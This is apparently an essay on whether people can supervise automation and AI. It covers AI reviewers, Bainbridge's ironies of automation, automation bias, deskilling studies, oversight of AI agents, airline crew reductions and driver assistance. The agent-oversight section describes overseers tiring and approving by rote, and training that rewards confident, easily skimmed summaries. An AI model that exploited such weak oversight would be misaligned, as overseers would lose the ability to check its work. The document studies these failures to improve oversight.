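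The danger is that an AI reviewer makes the same mistakes as the AI it checks. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 language models, mostly on multiple-choice tests. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If each question had three equally tempting wrong answers, they would do so 33% of the time by chance. Larger and more accurate models made more similar errors, so this problem may grow as AI improves. This is Catalini and colleagues' main objection to AI reviewers, which they think will give firms false confidence.

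Lijo tested a different weakness by having an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, review briefs that each contained nine figures from company filings. The model could look up any figure in the source. When 30% of the drafts contained an error and the model knew it, no errors got through. When Lijo told it the rate was 3%, it looked up about seven fewer figures per brief, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. It corrected every error it looked up, so the errors that got through were all in figures it hadn't checked. Telling it to treat the 3% figure as unverified hardly helped. An AI reviewer can apply the break-even rule sensibly and still do harm if someone gives it the wrong error rate.

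AI reviewers do worse when they have no source to consult. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two models on scientific manuscripts and judged them unsuitable for scoring or screening papers or checking their figures, although a combination of different models might do better. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) explains that in software, an AI reviewer from another company shares fewer of the original model's errors, but can only compare code with code unless it has a separate statement of what the program should do.

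Mathematics has the cheapest checks. A proof checker is a program that confirms that each step of a formal proof follows from fixed rules. Running one costs very little and avoids errors from human fatigue, and nobody has to understand how the AI found the proof. Catalini and colleagues call this "easy verification". People still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they intended.

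Proofs can cover part of an ordinary business too. The shop's engineers could prove that its software never refunds more than the customer paid and never pays twice for the same order. No clerk would then need to check for those mistakes, however often the AI erred. But no proof can establish that a parcel went missing. A person or a program has to ask the courier, who may be wrong.

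## How well people supervise automation

The clerk in these calculations catches 70% of the AI's mistakes when she is alert and 35% when she is tired. Both figures are hypothetical. The evidence about real supervisors comes from control rooms, flight simulators, hospitals and, more recently, people who work with AI agents.

### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes the basic difficulty of supervising automation, mainly in industrial plants run from a control room. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate as much of the operators' work as they can. The operator is left with the tasks the designers couldn't work out how to automate, and she also has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But automation deprives her of what she needs to watch it well and to take over from it.

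An operator who takes over from an automated system needs skill and knowledge of what the plant has been doing. Experienced operators bring a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while novices make it swing back and forth around the target. Someone who has only watched for years may have become a novice again, and she has to take over just when the process is behaving strangely and needs more skill than usual. Operators who ran plants by hand used to come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but there is no time for that in an emergency. The first supervisors of an automated plant can rely on what they learned when they ran it by hand, but their successors never had that practice.

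In the refund shop, the software would handle claims for lost parcels and wrong sizes, leaving the clerk to deal with organised fraud. She learned to recognise fraud by handling thousands of ordinary claims, which she would no longer see.

Watching for rare errors is no easier. The psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a blank clock face in equal steps and report its rare double steps. They missed more of these as the session went on. Bainbridge concluded from such research that even a highly motivated person can't keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour if very little happens. A clerk who spends 30 seconds checking each refund, with one in 200 wrong, meets a mistake about every 100 minutes. Making her keep a log might not help, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

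If the computer decides faster than a person and takes more into account, the supervisor can't check its reasoning as it works. She can only judge whether the results look acceptable, yet the firm may have bought the computer because her judgment wasn't good enough.

Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely get to practise. She still expected people to keep a substantial role, because some tasks wouldn't be worth the cost of automating and the public wouldn't accept dangerous systems with no human involved.

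### Missing what the machine misses

Automation complacency is the drop in a supervisor's attention when a machine is usually right. Automation bias is the related habit of relying on a machine's prompts instead of looking for oneself. It leads to errors of omission, when the person fails to act because the machine gave no warning, and errors of commission, when the person follows bad advice despite evidence against it.

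Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people with and without a computer aid. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics: Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), 80 student volunteers flew a basic flight simulator, half of them with the aid, which monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended what to do. The aid was very reliable but not perfect, and the students without it performed better.

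However, the experimenters chose how often the aid failed. Skitka's report to NASA on this research, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, adds that people with the aid did modestly better on the events it handled correctly. If an aid fails rarely enough, those small gains could outweigh the losses from its failures. The experiment is strong evidence that people stop checking for themselves, but it can't show whether a particular workplace would be better off without such an aid.

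### More automation, worse recovery

The same trade-off appears when researchers compare different amounts of automation. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, call it the lumberjack effect, because the higher the tree, the harder it falls. Their evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis in which three of them and another colleague ranked the set-ups in each of 18 experiments from least to most automated, then calculated how closely that ranking matched people's performance. A score of 1 means that performance always rose with automation, and −1 that it always fell.

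While the automation worked, the average score was 0.51. When it broke down and people had to do the task by hand, the average was −0.34. The harm was greatest, with a score of −0.90 after a breakdown, where automation went from analysing information to choosing the action, although few of the experiments measured that step. In the refund shop, the software would go from estimating the chance of fraud to telling the clerk to refuse the claim. These scores show which way performance moved but not how far, so a firm couldn't use them to work out what a breakdown would cost.

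Jamieson and Skraaning point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018) that only four of the 18 experiments included participants who weren't students. Only one of those four, with air traffic controllers, tested how well people worked by hand after the automation failed, and it found no effect of the amount of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning also ran their own experiment with licensed operators in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator, and reported in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019) that the lumberjack effect didn't appear.

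Wickens and colleagues reply that this wasn't a proper test. A valve in the plant failed, while the software that helped the operators kept working. With only eight crews per condition, the experiment might also have missed a real effect, and the operators' own ratings did fit the theory. Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their doubts in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020). The point about the valve is convincing, because people who cope well with a broken plant and working software may still cope badly with broken software. But accepting it leaves very little evidence about professionals either way.

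### Does a person improve on the AI?

A firm deciding whether to keep a supervisor needs to know how the AI would do without one. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. But on tasks where people did better than the AI, the combination tended to do better than either alone. Combinations also did better at creating content than at making decisions.

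The same researchers have repeated the exercise for generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents searched the literature and extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. The researchers measured differences in standard deviations:

| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Person with AI, against person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
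| Person with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

If scores follow a bell curve, +0.53 means the average person with AI outscored about 70% of people without it. The second row matters more for whether people keep a role in decisions. A supervisor who corrected some of the AI's wrong decisions and left the rest alone would do better than the AI alone. So if a person and an AI together make worse decisions than the AI would alone, the person must sometimes be overruling the AI when it is right.

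The break-even rule in the previous section ignored this cost. Suppose the clerk's $2 check catches mistakes worth an average of $2.80 per refund, but she also refuses one valid claim in 50, and each wrong refusal costs the shop $50 in lost business. Those refusals reduce the value of her check by about $1, to $1.80, which is less than the $2 it costs.

Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI divided the work, but they warn that other features of those experiments might explain this. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included the AI working alone. The analysis covered only peer-reviewed papers, so many of the AI systems were probably out of date by the time it was done. Doing a task with an AI's help also differs from supervising an AI that does the task itself. And an average can understate the value of a supervisor who makes ordinary decisions slightly worse but prevents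 a disaster.

### Endoscopists who worked with AI

The best-known recent test of Bainbridge's claim about lost skill comes from bowel examinations. Endoscopists search the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. The study compared 795 examinations from the three months before the system arrived with 648 that the same 19 doctors did without AI in the three months after. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

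All the doctors had done more than 2,000 examinations, so inexperience can't explain the fall. But the study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations nearly doubled. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the patients may have differed in other ways. Zhou (2025) notes in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the study had no data on how long the doctors spent looking, which could greatly affect what they found.

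Another result is a reason for caution about the study. When the doctors used AI in the second period, they found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, down from 28.4% before they had it. Either AI made them worse even while it was helping, or something else had changed, such as the patients or the pace of work. This smaller difference could also be chance. The number of advanced adenomas they found per examination without AI hardly changed.

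A Norwegian trial took the AI away again. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
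| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse afterwards than before. Some of the inexperienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

The two results may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may fade once doctors stop using AI. In that case, it would be more a lapse of attention than a loss of skill. They also describe a three-year study in which detection without AI held steady, though growing experience could have hidden a decline. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls that study reassuring. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a recent review of AI and clinical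 reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. The evidence that AI erodes expert skill is therefore much weaker than the evidence that people monitor reliable machines poorly.

### Overseeing AI agents

The supervisor of an AI agent has much more to follow than a spot on a screen. In an August position paper, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". Two of them had earlier argued against building fully autonomous agents, so they want human oversight to work.

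One explanation for poor supervision is workload. The person who uses an agent is usually also its supervisor, and she has her own work to finish. The agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than she can read them, and it keeps asking for permission. After enough harmless requests, she stops paying attention to what she approves. She starts to trust that the agent will do what its plan says, or assumes that code is correct because it passed some tests. She also gets less practice doing the work herself, so she becomes worse at recognising mistakes when she does look.

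A tired supervisor's approvals may make the agent harder to supervise, because developers can use approvals as a sign of success when they train the next version. If tired people approve whatever is confident and easy to skim, training will favour summaries like that, and the next supervisor will find even less to question.

Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and don't measure it. Some of their evidence for declining skill comes from users' accounts of their own work, or from tasks such as essay writing that differ from supervision. The evidence for the attention problem is stronger, since an agent that is nearly always right puts its supervisor in the conditions in which Mackworth's observers did badly.

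Their remedies include:

- deliberate friction, such as making a supervisor record her own decision before she sees the agent's
- breaks, shared shifts, and rotation between work with and without AI
- regular practice at the underlying task without AI
- known errors planted in the agent's output, to test whether she catches them
- separating the supervisor's job from that of anyone who gains when the agent's work goes through.

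They also suggest asking for fewer approvals and grouping related actions into one review. This would save the supervisor's attention for decisions that need it, but it would also let the agent do more between checks. A firm that did this would move away from having a person approve every action.

### Do the remedies work?

Mitchell and colleagues don't test their proposals but call for others to do so. They cite early evidence that friction can reduce excessive reliance on AI, but people may like systems that include it less. A software company whose customers can switch to a smoother product has a reason to leave the friction out.

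Older experiments on similar remedies had mixed results. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick trained people to recognise automation bias. The training helped them reject bad advice (reducing errors of commission), but they still missed problems the machine hadn't flagged (errors of omission). In the same experiment, crews of two missed as much as people working alone, which suggests that a second reviewer may not make up for an inattentive first one. The EU's rule that two people must confirm a face match may work better because they must do so separately.

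Telling people they are responsible may not be enough either. Mosier, Skitka and Heers held some pilots in a simulator accountable and found no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. Some pilots also remembered seeing evidence that was never there, so a firm can't rely on a supervisor's account of what she checked.

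Doctors in Poland came close to testing rotation by accident, because they did nearly half of their examinations without AI after it arrived. If AI caused the fall in detection, regular work without it wasn't enough to prevent the harm. If something else caused the fall, the study gives no reason to think the doctors needed the practice. Bainbridge also recommended a short period of hands-on control in each shift, or simulator practice where that was impractical.

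Better information might help supervisors more than practice does. According to slides published by NASA, making an automated system's workings visible can reduce the harm when it fails. In the 2026 meta-analysis, people gained more from AI that came with explanations. But Mitchell and colleagues warn that an explanation can be wrong and still increase trust.

Planted errors measure the supervisor directly. Suppose a clerk checks 1,000 refunds a week and five contain real mistakes. If her manager plants another 20, she should catch about 14 of them if she is alert and about seven if she is tired. At $2 a check, the test costs $40 a week, or 4 cents a refund. It also gives her 25 errors to find instead of five, which might help her stay alert. Bainbridge thought that artificially raising a computer's failure rate was a mistake, because operators would stop trusting the computer. The manager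 could reduce that risk by telling clerks that some of the errors are tests.

### Remove the supervisor, or give the machine less

One response is to remove the supervisor. If she misses most mistakes and sometimes overrules correct decisions, the firm can save her wages and lose little. Gwern drew this conclusion from advanced chess. Bainbridge accepted part of it, since she thought failures that develop within seconds need an automatic response. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the plant.

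The opposite response is to automate less, so that people stay engaged. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) describes an experiment in which a computer found and identified targets and, in one version, the pilot made the final decision to fire. Pilots responded faster on a separate monitoring task in that version than under full automation. They also tracked more accurately with either kind of automation than by hand, so the machine could do much of the work without taking over the decision. This fits the finding that the harm grows when automation begins to choose the action.

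The better response depends partly on what happens when the machine stops. Bainbridge's solution for a process that is simple and cheap to shut down was automatic shutdown. Refund software, unlike an aircraft in flight, can pause for an hour while somebody investigates, so the shop doesn't need a clerk ready to take over at any moment.

Whether a firm should automate less also depends on how often failures happen and what they cost. Suppose a firm makes 10,000 decisions a month, and leaving the final choice to people costs 20 cents more per decision, or $2,000 a month. The software goes badly wrong ten times a month. People who make the choices themselves rescue eight of those cases, while people who only watch rescue three. Automating less is then worthwhile if the five extra rescues save more than $400 each on average. If the software improves and goes wrong only twice a month, the same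 rescue rates give one extra rescue a month, which has to save more than $2,000.

Remedies for inattention work in a similar way. Suppose breaks and practice add 50 cents to the $2 cost of checking a refund, but raise the share of mistakes the clerk catches from 35% to 70%. If each mistake costs $400, the shop would keep her until the AI's error rate fell below about 0.9%, instead of 1.4%. The remedies would extend her job, but an AI that keeps improving could still replace her.

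A long trial could show whether firms should remove the supervisor. Firms would randomly assign work to an AI alone or to the same AI with a supervisor who had proper breaks, regular practice and enough time. If the supervised work was no better, even at avoiding the most expensive mistakes, the case for removing the supervisor would be very strong. The case for giving the AI less autonomy would require evidence that professionals who keep the final decision handle real automation failures better, by enough to make up for slower routine work. Most experiments so far have used students or measured average performance, so they can't settle the matter.

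Competition may favour removing human supervisors before anyone has run those trials. A firm that automates less is at a disadvantage every day but benefits only when something goes wrong.

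## Airliners: from five crew members to two pilots

Airlines have had to decide several times whether to keep a crew member once equipment could do that person's job. A long-distance airliner of the late 1940s might carry two pilots, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. By the 1980s new airliners needed only the two pilots. They have kept both for over forty years, although an autopilot now flies most of the cruise.

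### How three jobs disappeared

Airlines stopped carrying radio operators, who handled messages in Morse code, once voice radio let pilots talk to controllers directly. Navigators worked out an aircraft's position over the oceans, partly from the stars. In the 1960s and 1970s airlines replaced them with Doppler radar and then with inertial navigation, which calculates position from the aircraft's own movements. The flight engineer looked after the engines, fuel and electrical systems. Automatic controls took over most of that work, and screens warn the pilots of a fault and list the steps for dealing with it.

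The flight engineer's departure had as much to do with rules and unions as with equipment. Nick Komons, historian of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), described the early history in the agency's staff magazine, *World* (1981). Douglas designed its DC-6, which entered service in 1947, for two pilots. After a series of crashes that year, regulators required a flight engineer on every four-engine airliner above 80,000 pounds. None of the crashes had been caused by the lack of an engineer, and the rule did not cover the 73,000-pound DC-4, the type involved in most of them. American Airlines protested that there was "nothing whatever for a flight engineer to do in a DC-6".

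Jets made the dispute worse. One Boeing 707 could do the work of five DC-6s without needing more pilots in the cockpit, so pilots feared for their jobs. Their union insisted that a qualified pilot fill the third seat, which at several airlines belonged to engineers trained as mechanics. To avoid strikes, some airlines kept the engineer and added a third pilot, who drew full pay and had no meaningful duties. Eliminating this fourth position took nearly six years and a presidential commission.

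In 1965 the FAA replaced the weight rule with an assessment of the crew's workload, and certified the DC-9 for two pilots. But union opposition forced United Airlines to fly its Boeing 737s with three-person cockpit crews until 1981, according to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*.

Removing one cockpit position saves an airline more than one salary. Suppose an aircraft flies 3,600 hours a year and each crew member flies 720. The airline needs five full crews for that aircraft, so going from three people per crew to two cuts its cockpit staff from 15 to 10.

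### Two pilots or three?

In 1980 the FAA certified the DC-9-80, a longer DC-9, for two pilots. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the main American pilots' union, objected, and President Reagan gave three experts 120 days to settle the matter. Their *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) also covered the Boeing 757 and 767 and the Airbus A310, which were still in development.

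ALPA argued that a third person added a margin of safety when the workload was heavy, watched for other aircraft, and could help if a pilot fell ill. It didn't claim that two pilots were unsafe, but it complained that the FAA had measured the physical work of flying the DC-9-80 and not the mental work. Manufacturers and airlines replied that a third person with little to do would get bored and distract the others.

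The Task Force compared accidents on American passenger jets from 1971 to 1980:

| Accident rate | Crews of two | Crews of three |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents, per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related accidents, per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| Crew-related accidents, per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

The gap in the first row is statistically significant, but it comes mostly from turbulence injuries on the Boeing 747. The differences in the crew-related rates go in opposite directions because aircraft with three crew members made longer flights, and neither difference is significant.

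Some evidence favoured a third crew member. In voluntary safety reports, crews of two strayed from their assigned altitude more often than crews of three. When crews of three saw another aircraft in time to avoid it, the third member had seen it first in 37% of cases. But crews of three reported more near-collisions per departure. Between 1971 and 1980, a crew member became incapacitated on 59 flights, and none led to a fatal accident.

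McLucas and colleagues concluded that two pilots could fly the DC-9-80 safely and that a third crew member "would not be justified in the interest of safety". They expected the same to be true of the three newer aircraft, as designed, once those were certified. ALPA's leaders agreed to abide by the verdict.

The comparison couldn't isolate the effect of crew size, because crews of two and three mostly flew different aircraft. But jets with two pilots had already made more than 19 million departures over 14 years, so a large increase in danger would have been hard to miss.

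### What the second pilot is for

With the autopilot engaged, pilots are on the loop for much of a flight, ready to take over. The size of the cockpit crew has hardly changed since the 1980s, but automation does far more of the flying than it did in 1950.

The second pilot checks the first one's decisions and takes over if the first collapses. *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) cites American records from the 1980s that are good evidence for the value of a replacement. Pilots became incapacitated 51 times on scheduled airline flights, and each time the other pilot landed safely. Charter and similar flights had 32 such cases and 32 deaths, all on aircraft with a single pilot.

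European rules require two pilots on all commercial passenger flights in jets. Regulators certify some small jets, such as the HondaJet, for one pilot when their owners fly privately. Rutten and colleagues explain that the rule is stricter for large aircraft partly because more people would die in a crash.

However, a second pilot doesn't guarantee a rescue. In June 2009 Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, was cruising from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with two co-pilots at the controls while the captain rested. Ice blocked the speed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected. One co-pilot pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift, and he kept it up for most of the fall despite repeated stall warnings. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, but none of the three worked out what was happening. The aircraft hit the ocean less than three minutes later,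 killing all 228 people on board. French investigators found in 2012 that the co-pilots had never trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings.

This is the hazard that Bainbridge described in industrial plants, where operators who mostly watch have to take over when conditions are most unusual. Pilots may not lose the physical skill of flying. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still control the aircraft and read the instruments well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments. Those whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying did worse at these mental tasks.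 The sample was small, but the results suggest that practising manual control would address only part of the problem.

### One pilot awake, one asleep

On very long flights, airlines carry extra pilots so that some can rest. Manufacturers have proposed using only two pilots, who would take turns flying alone during the cruise while the other sleeps. European guidance already lets one pilot nap for up to 45 minutes while the other flies, followed by 20 minutes to wake up fully. Under the proposal, each rest period would last two to two and a half hours.

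The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of whether this would be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. The study's *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) drew on two simulator experiments, a survey of pilots and earlier research.

The experiment in an Airbus A320 simulator tested tiredness and boredom. The pilots who stayed at the controls while their colleague rested found the workload comfortable but were bored, and 80% of crews reported high levels of fatigue. Several pilots thought they had nodded off for a moment. When the experimenters cut a rest period short and then simulated an engine fire, crews handled the fire as well as they did without a rest period, but the resting pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire began. Crews said they found it hard to work as a team again after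 the interruption.

In the Airbus A350 simulator, pilots flying alone faced equipment failures and a passenger's medical emergency. One pilot chose an unsuitable airport for an emergency landing, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the resting pilot returned. Complex failures gave some pilots a high workload. The procedure required the resting pilot to wait for a fixed time after waking before helping. Most participants struggled to follow this rule, and a captain who wakes to an emergency would probably step in early.

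Three obstacles stood out:

- **Cross-checking.** Software can check some predictable tasks, but the researchers found no substitute for a colleague who questions a decision.
- **Incapacitation.** In a simulation from 1971, pilots took between 30 seconds and four minutes to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated, with an average of 90 seconds. No existing sensor does this as reliably. Cabin crew could look in every 15 minutes, but they might be too late, and cargo flights have no cabin crew.
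- **Grogginess.** Earlier research suggests that a person's thinking can stay impaired for up to 35 minutes after waking. The A320 experiment found no effect on how crews performed, but it had few participants.

Two more mundane problems may be just as hard to solve. If a cabin loses pressure suddenly at 35,000 feet, people typically have 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness, and the sleeping pilot would have to wake up and put on a mask in that time. The pilot at the controls also couldn't leave to use the toilet, and healthy pilots go a little more than two hours between visits on average.

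Rutten and colleagues concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate an equal level of safety, which is far from proving that the idea is dangerous. Their study started from today's cockpits, and manufacturers hadn't given them details of the systems planned for future ones.

The economic analysis is more surprising, because it found that airlines should expect no savings. They would have to pay for new equipment, procedures and training, and could gain only if regulators let two pilots work longer shifts. The researchers saw no sign of such a change. Under current limits, a flight long enough to need three pilots would still need three.

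EASA has since shifted its rulemaking toward better cockpit technology for two-pilot flights. It might reconsider smaller crews once that technology has proved useful in normal service. Two-pilot crews will therefore be the first to use the equipment that could eventually replace the second pilot.

### The Citation jets get their second pilot back

American regulators recently reversed a crew reduction. Cessna built some older Citation business jets for two pilots, but from 1984 the FAA granted exemptions that let trained pilots fly them alone. It reasoned that no data showed a loss of safety and that owners would save money. In September 2026 it ended the exemptions. The FAA's *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026) cites safety concerns and widespread non-compliance. The change affects roughly 1,250 aircraft, according to *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot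 Exemption for Cessna Citation 500* (Comoglio, 2026).

Citations flown by one pilot have twice the accident rate of those flown by two, according to the summary published with Godlewski's *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization* (2026). The summary also reports that 13 of 14 training providers lost their exemptions or failed to get them after investigators found problems such as improper training and falsified records. Poor training may therefore explain some of the accidents. Owners who fly themselves may also differ from professional crews in experience. Business aviation groups asked the FAA to release its data (Ryan, *Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions*, 2026).

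In October, the FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, conceded that the decision had looked abrupt but said it rested on years of data (*Bedford Agrees To Continue Cessna Citation Single-pilot Discussion*, AIN, 2026). He was open to a new route combining extra training with changes to the aircraft. *FAA Weighs Restoring Citation Single-Pilot Operations* (Daleo, 2026) describes one possibility, a supplemental type certificate, which is the FAA's approval of a modified design. Owners would then have to show that the modified jet was as safe with one pilot as with two, instead of relying on an exemption.

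### Pilots' unions and the second seat

ALPA accepted the loss of the third crew member but has fought hard to keep the second pilot. It campaigns with European and international pilots' groups under the slogan "Safety Starts with Two". In 2018 it helped defeat a proposal in Congress for federal research into single-pilot cargo aircraft. That suggests the unions want to keep evidence for smaller crews from being gathered, as well as to dispute it.

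Pilots have an obvious interest in the outcome, as they did when they demanded a third pilot on the first jets. But the EASA study supports their main arguments about cross-checking and incapacitation, and their case for keeping the second pilot is much stronger than their case for a third crew member was in 1981. By then, two-person crews had already flown millions of flights safely. No airline has a comparable record of flying large jets with a single pilot.

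### Aircraft that fly without a pilot on board

Some aircraft already fly without a pilot on board. Crews on the ground have flown military drones for decades. Zipline, an American company, had made more than a million drone deliveries by 2024, with each supervisor watching several aircraft. These small drones carry no passengers, so a crash does far less harm than the loss of an airliner.

Emergency systems can also land some small aircraft. The FAA first approved Garmin's Autoland in 2020. A passenger can start it with a button, or it starts by itself if the pilot stops responding. It then picks an airport, keeps controllers informed, lands and stops the engines. Its first use in a real emergency came in December 2025, when a twin-engine Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure over Colorado. According to the aircraft's operator, the two pilots were conscious and chose to let the system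 land. Autoland partly addresses the problem of incapacitation, but an emergency landing in a small aircraft is much simpler than managing every kind of failure in an airliner.

Cargo and air taxi companies want to remove the pilot from the whole flight. In 2023 Reliable Robotics flew a Cessna Caravan, a single-engine cargo aircraft, with nobody on board and a remote pilot supervising. Wisk, a Boeing subsidiary, first flew its latest pilotless air taxi in December 2025. By the end of 2025, neither company had FAA approval to fly commercially without a pilot on board. China has moved faster. In March 2025 its regulator allowed two operators to carry paying passengers in EHang's two-seat electric aircraft, which has no pilot's controls. The flights are short sightseeing trips, and people on the ground monitor them.

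These aircraft show that full autonomy is becoming practical for short, simple flights, but they don't yet show the same for an airliner with 180 people on board, which may be hours from the nearest runway when something fails.

### What keeps the second pilot in place?

Pilots' fairly small share of the cost of a flight is a weak explanation for the halt. Suppose a two-hour flight carries 180 passengers and each pilot costs the airline $250 an hour. Removing one pilot would save $500, or $2.78 per passenger. The International Air Transport Association, which represents airlines, forecast in June 2025 that the industry would make a profit of about $7.20 per passenger that year. An airline that saved $2.78 per passenger while its rivals didn't would have a considerable advantage.

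The cost of accidents doesn't fully explain why airliners still have two pilots either. If a crash costs the airline $1.5 billion, a second pilot who costs $500 per flight is worth the money only if they prevent at least one crash in every three million flights. Airlines had seven fatal accidents in about 40 million flights in 2024, or one in nearly six million. On these figures, an airline could save money by removing the second pilot even if its fatal accident rate more than doubled. Regulators wouldn't allow that, because they require a smaller crew to be just as safe, no matter how much money it would save.

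Equal safety is also very hard to prove. Showing with 95% confidence that single-pilot flying has no more than one fatal accident per six million flights would take about 17 million flights without one. The 1981 Task Force had a record of about that size because smaller jets had been flying with two pilots since the 1960s. Airlines can't build such a record for single-pilot flights while the rules forbid them, so the case has to rest on simulators, small aircraft and equipment tests.

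Passengers' fears may also matter, but they can't explain why large cargo jets carry two pilots too. The immediate reason is that the rules require two pilots. Unions help defend those rules, though they haven't stopped manufacturers from asking regulators to change them. The lack of safety evidence is the most important cause, since EASA has said it will consider smaller crews if the technology is shown to be safe.

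The forty-year halt is therefore weak evidence that a two-pilot crew is a stable equilibrium. For most of that time no one could have replaced the second pilot safely, and airlines were never free to try. The flight engineer's history is another reason for caution. The two-pilot DC-6 first carried passengers 34 years before the Task Force's verdict, and an observer in 1975 could easily have concluded that large airliners would always need three people. A better test would be for regulators to allow cargo airlines to fly large jets with one pilot. If the airlines still paid for two, that would show the second pilot was worth the money.

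## Cars: driver assistance and driverless taxis

Several American states let companies run cars with nobody at the wheel, so driving provides a test that aviation can't yet. Automated driving has split into two markets. Car makers sell private buyers systems that steer and control speed while the owner watches the road (SAE's level 2). Taxi companies have spent billions of dollars on cars that need no driver.

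### Assistance that needs constant attention

According to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2024), which American car insurers fund, more than half of the new models on sale in the United States in 2023 offered a level 2 system. Federal rules did little to bring this about. Kidd (2024), in *On vehicle automation, federal regulators have some catching up to do*, complained that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had issued no regulations to make driving automation safe and only investigated defects and recalled cars afterwards.

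Buyers of partial automation don't seem to get much safety for their money. IIHS compared police-reported crashes in 17 states for Nissan and BMW models with different equipment. Nissan Rogues with automatic emergency braking had 49% fewer front-to-rear crashes than Rogues with no crash avoidance features. Rogues that also had Nissan's level 2 system had 62% fewer, but the system doesn't seem to explain the further reduction, which was just as large on slow roads, where drivers can hardly use it. Those Rogues were also more likely to have good headlights, and the difference was greatest in the dark. BMW's system had no significant effect on how often cars strayed out of their lane. The institute's president called partial automation "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats". The newest cars in the study were 2019 models, so current systems may do better.

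Drivers also pay less attention when a system helps them drive. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes two month-long experiments with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In one, 29 people drove a Volvo whose assistance system required them to keep their hands on the wheel. They ate, groomed themselves and used electronics more with the system on than when driving unaided. In the other, 14 people drove a Tesla for about 12,000 miles with its Autopilot system on. Autopilot warned them to pay attention 3,858 times, or about once every three miles. Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of first warnings rose by 26%, while the rate at which warnings escalated fell by 64%. The drivers had learned to nudge the wheel just in time, and they looked away from the road more often around each warning than at the start.

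Half of the warnings went to people who already had a hand on the wheel, so the car was detecting attention poorly. Cameras that follow the driver's eyes are harder to fool. Even so, when IIHS first rated the attention safeguards in level 2 cars, it found they were not robust enough.

### Who pays when the driver looks away

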